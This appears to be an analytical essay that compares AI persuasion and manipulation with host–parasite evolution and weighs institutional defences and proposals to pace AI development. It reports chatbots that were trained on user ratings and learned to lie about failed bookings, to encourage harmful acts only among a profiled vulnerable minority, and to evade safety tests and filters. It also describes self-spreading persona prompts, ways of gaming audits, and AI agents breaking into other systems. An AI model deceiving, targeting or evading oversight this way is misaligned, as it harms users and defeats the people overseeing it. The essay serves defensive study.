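Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to give it.

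Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second task vulnerable in this way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Average effects can hide this kind of targeting. If a chatbot moved 2% of its users by 30 points and had no effect on the rest, the average shift would be 0.6 points, which could be mistaken for evidence that people resist persuasion.

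Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't distinguish the chatbot that targeted the 2% from the original model. An auditor with access to real conversations would have a better chance, because a random sample of 300 has only about a 0.2% probability of including none from the vulnerable 2%. But the auditor would still have to recognise the manipulation, and the AI judges that Williams and colleagues tried often missed the subtler kinds.

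Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Making up to 75% of the training data examples of safe behaviour barely reduced the harm, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Having a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to discourage people from booking instead, which the filter let through. Training with the filter selected for behaviour that passed it, just as a host's new defence selects for parasites that can evade it.

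The experiments used simulated users whose feedback the researchers designed to be exploitable, so they show what training can do when manipulation is rewarded, but not how often real people would reward it. When Williams and colleagues tried to reward results over up to ten steps of a conversation, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much. Slow manipulation with a delayed reward may be harder to learn, somewhat as a parasite struggles to evolve a change that needs several mutations. The researchers expected better training methods to make it easier.

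They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on real people's ratings learned to mislead the raters. Five months after Williams and colleagues published their results, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, trained partly on the same kind of ratings. This release made the basic mechanism more credible, but OpenAI had changed other things too, and its account contains no evidence that the model singled out a vulnerable minority.

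### Are AI personas parasites?

In the same spring, some GPT-4o users began announcing on Reddit that they had "awakened" a conscious being in their chatbot. Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of their accounts and describes a common pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). The persona, the character the chatbot plays, wrote manifestos about spirals and AI consciousness, and the user posted them. Many users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, and about half worked. In the article's comments, Lopez appears to have recorded 115 cases and to guess that the total is between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

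Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it harms the user as well as spreading itself, and thinks most of these personas do cause harm, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Biologists define manipulation by the parasite's gain, not by harm to the host. The evidence on these personas comes from people who chose to post, so it can't show what happened to people who met such a persona and lost interest.

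An infected animal's odd behaviour may be the parasite's adaptation, the host's adaptation, or a by-product of infection. The same three explanations are possible for the mystical text that chatbots produced and users spread. Versions that people were more likely to copy may have spread further, users may have acted for their own reasons, or a chatbot trained to please may have produced the text for people who liked that kind of writing.

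One commenter argued that someone who believes a conscious being needs help will naturally post on its behalf, which looks more like misguided altruism than infection. The commenter added that an account of Christianity as a text that copies itself would leave out the fact that Christians believe it. Lopez replied that a willing host can still have a parasite. Another reader argued that personas claiming to be conscious will spread whether or not the claim is true. That may be right, but as the first commenter answered, predicting which texts spread still requires knowing why people believe and share them. Researchers could study this by giving different seeds to randomly chosen volunteers and counting how many pass each one on.

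*Persona Parasitology*, by Kulveit's co-author Raymond Douglas, treats the copied pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as a symptom, so even a sincerely friendly persona could belong to a harmful pattern. Douglas expects patterns that depend on a long private relationship to become milder, because a user who breaks down stops taking part. Patterns that spread by getting into the training data of future models could be more harmful, since they need the user only until the text is online.

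Douglas also predicted that distinct strains would specialise in different routes, and that attempts to suppress them would produce subtler ones within months. Personas that still looked much alike in late 2026 would count against the theory. For now these predictions rest on analogy alone. Douglas lists several reasons the analogy could fail: texts can recombine freely, AI systems can reason about what to try next, and companies replace the models every few months. Developers can also redesign the whole environment in which the patterns spread.

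*Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* compares AI to the fungus that controls ants, and calls any system "parasitic" if it uses people as mere means to its goals. This definition doesn't require anything to copy itself, so most of what parasitology could predict no longer applies.

The closest experiment used AI systems as hosts. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed messages that get one AI agent to adopt a belief and pass it to others. They had a language model rewrite the messages and kept those that spread best. Some messages survived ten handovers between agents, although their content often drifted towards something the agents found more acceptable. Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune.

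A simple defence can beat messages found through a long search. But an operator can add a warning to every agent's instructions at once, and the agents cannot forget it, so we can infer little about people from this result. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect these defences to face a harder test in larger networks of agents, because more virulent messages will have more chances to evolve.

### What people can do that hosts can't

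Optimists reply that AI should be compared with human learning rather than human evolution, because people defend themselves by learning and can pass on a warning the day they learn it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that societies prepare for AI systems whose spread they can't prevent. It divides the possible measures into making harmful uses harder, stopping those uses from succeeding, and repairing the damage afterwards.

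But societies don't always learn quickly. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm, and that some damage from AI may be irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to make societies more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested". Culture clearly gives people an advantage over copepods, but nobody has shown that it is large enough to keep pace with AI.

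Defenders can use AI too. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the most capable systems exist for a while before similar ones are widely available, and that defenders could use this lead. In computer security, they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the tools to exploit them. Defending against influence is harder, because a developer can repair a program for all its users at once but can't make people less susceptible to flattery in the same way. The idea that defensive AI will protect people's judgement as well as it protects software is based only on an analogy between the two.

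People might also come to depend on it, as some hosts have come to depend on their parasites. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' trial, people followed 71.7% of manipulative recommendations without help and 53.7% with timely warnings from a second AI. Suppose that after years of relying on such warnings, people would follow 85% whenever the system failed to warn them. If w is the share of cases in which it works, they are still better off with it when

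53.7 × w + 85 × (1 − w) < 71.7,

which is true if it works more than about 42% of the time. The 85% is invented, but the calculation suggests that dependence alone is a fairly weak objection to a reasonably good monitor.

A stronger objection is that the monitors could be captured. A company that sells both the chatbot and the monitor has a reason to let some profitable manipulation through, and an attacker who gains control of a popular monitor can mislead all its users at once. Bernardi and colleagues describe a related problem with automated decisions, which is that people may have to rely on AI auditors to check AI work they can't check alone. Using monitors from several independent suppliers would help, unless the monitors were all built on the same model.

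Developers can also inspect, retrain or withdraw a chatbot, whereas a cricket can do none of these things to its worm. This is the clearest difference between the two cases, and it favours the human defenders. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, and Lopez noticed that activity around the personas declined at about that time. However, users campaigned to get the model back, and the company restored it within days. Customer demand may therefore stop a developer from withdrawing a model even when the developer has the technical power to do so.

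Withdrawing a model also works only if someone controls every copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, anyone can keep a copy. Bernardi and colleagues cite research in which small teams cheaply removed models' safeguards. They also report that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3, the leading model of 2020.

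The remaining hope for defenders is that persuasion has diminishing returns. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, training a chatbot with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its effect. If that rate continued, adding ten points would take nearly two million times as much computing power. But one update to GPT-4o added 3.5 points by means other than more computing power. A limit on how far one conversation can shift a political opinion also might not limit how dependent a lonely person becomes on a chatbot over a year.

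Slowness can be an advantage when both sides benefit from cooperating. In game-theory models of such cases, the slower-evolving species sometimes gets the better deal because its partner has to adjust. A regulator whose rules are hard to change might similarly benefit when a company wants access to its market. This argument rests only on analogy, and it fails when the manipulator doesn't need the regulator's cooperation, as in a covert campaign.

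### Institutional versions of the host's defences

Each of Del Giudice's four classes of host defence has a rough counterpart in institutions. These matches are analogies, but the persuasion trials and the work on spam provide some direct evidence for the first two rows of the table.

| Host defence | Institutional version | Cost | Does speed defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the parasite out | Checks that a real person owns an account | Less privacy, and some real people fail | Rewording doesn't help, but stolen accounts get through |
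| Make signals expensive to imitate | Limits on message length and speed, or a charge per message | Slower or dearer service for everyone | Gradually, if computing gets cheaper and charges don't rise |
| Complicate the signals | Unpublished and changing audit tests | Less openness, and honest firms struggle to comply | Yes, if the manipulator can try often |
| Increase robustness | Second approvals, waiting periods, repeat elections | Delay and duplicated work | Hardly, unless one AI influences everyone involved |

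Identity checks have helped against spam, but they do nothing about a chatbot that the user has chosen to talk to. The defence with the best evidence in that case is limiting the length and speed of the chatbot's replies, which removed part of the AI's advantage over elite debaters. These limits also make the chatbot less useful to someone who wants a long, quick answer.

Whether complicated rules hold up depends on how often an adversary can test them. Suppose an audit has 20 hidden yes-or-no criteria and reveals only whether a system passed. A developer could try all of the roughly one million combinations in 12 days at one per second, but would need almost 2,900 years at one per day. If the auditor also reported which criteria the system failed, the developer would need only two attempts, one to find the errors and one to correct them. Auditors can therefore gain a lot of protection by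 answering rarely and revealing little. Courts and legislatures usually can't do this, because people have a right to know the rules they must follow and why they lost a case.

Robustness doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation. If two officials must both approve a payment and a manipulator can mislead each of them 20% of the time, it succeeds in 4% of cases, provided their errors are independent. If both officials ask the same chatbot for advice, the figure could be as high as 20%. As more organisations rely on a few AI models, requiring a second approval may protect them less than it appears to.

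Some institutions can also repair the damage after a manipulation has succeeded. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections, and suggest doing the same where there is strong evidence of manipulation. A rerun doesn't have to be quick to work, but it takes a lot of money and public patience, and a government could abuse the power to order one.

### Slowing the faster side

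If defenders can't speed up enough, the alternative is to slow AI down. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the means to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now.

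Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a point close to the relative-speed argument. He said that companies might have to pace development so that society has time "to harden" around new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He was speaking after OpenAI's own agents had broken into other companies' systems, so he was concerned with more than persuasion.

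In the matching game, if parasites are twenty times as fast as hosts, hosts are ahead about 5% of the time. Halving the parasites' rate or doubling the hosts' rate raises this to about 9%. By analogy, slowing AI and speeding up institutions by the same factor would help equally, and neither would help much unless the change were large.

The title of Axios' article refers to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting even though all would do better by cooperating. An AI company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, even if every company would prefer that they all slow down. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws therefore called on the companies to set up a pacing framework together.

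Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei proposed in November that developers be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Of the responses timed in the previous section, only the withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o would have fitted within 90 days.

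In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows everyone could protect the company in front, but it could still be a good rule.

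Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks Amodei's proposal is a step in the right direction but far too small. He notes that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination and seems to imply that a domestic slowdown could be enough. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the United States' lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. They want to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

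Both sides of this argument mainly worry about losing control of much more capable systems. The proposals would slow the arrival of new models but not the optimization of existing ones, which leaves a large gap in defence against manipulation. A wait between frontier models wouldn't stop anyone from making a small open-source model more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did using a reward model.
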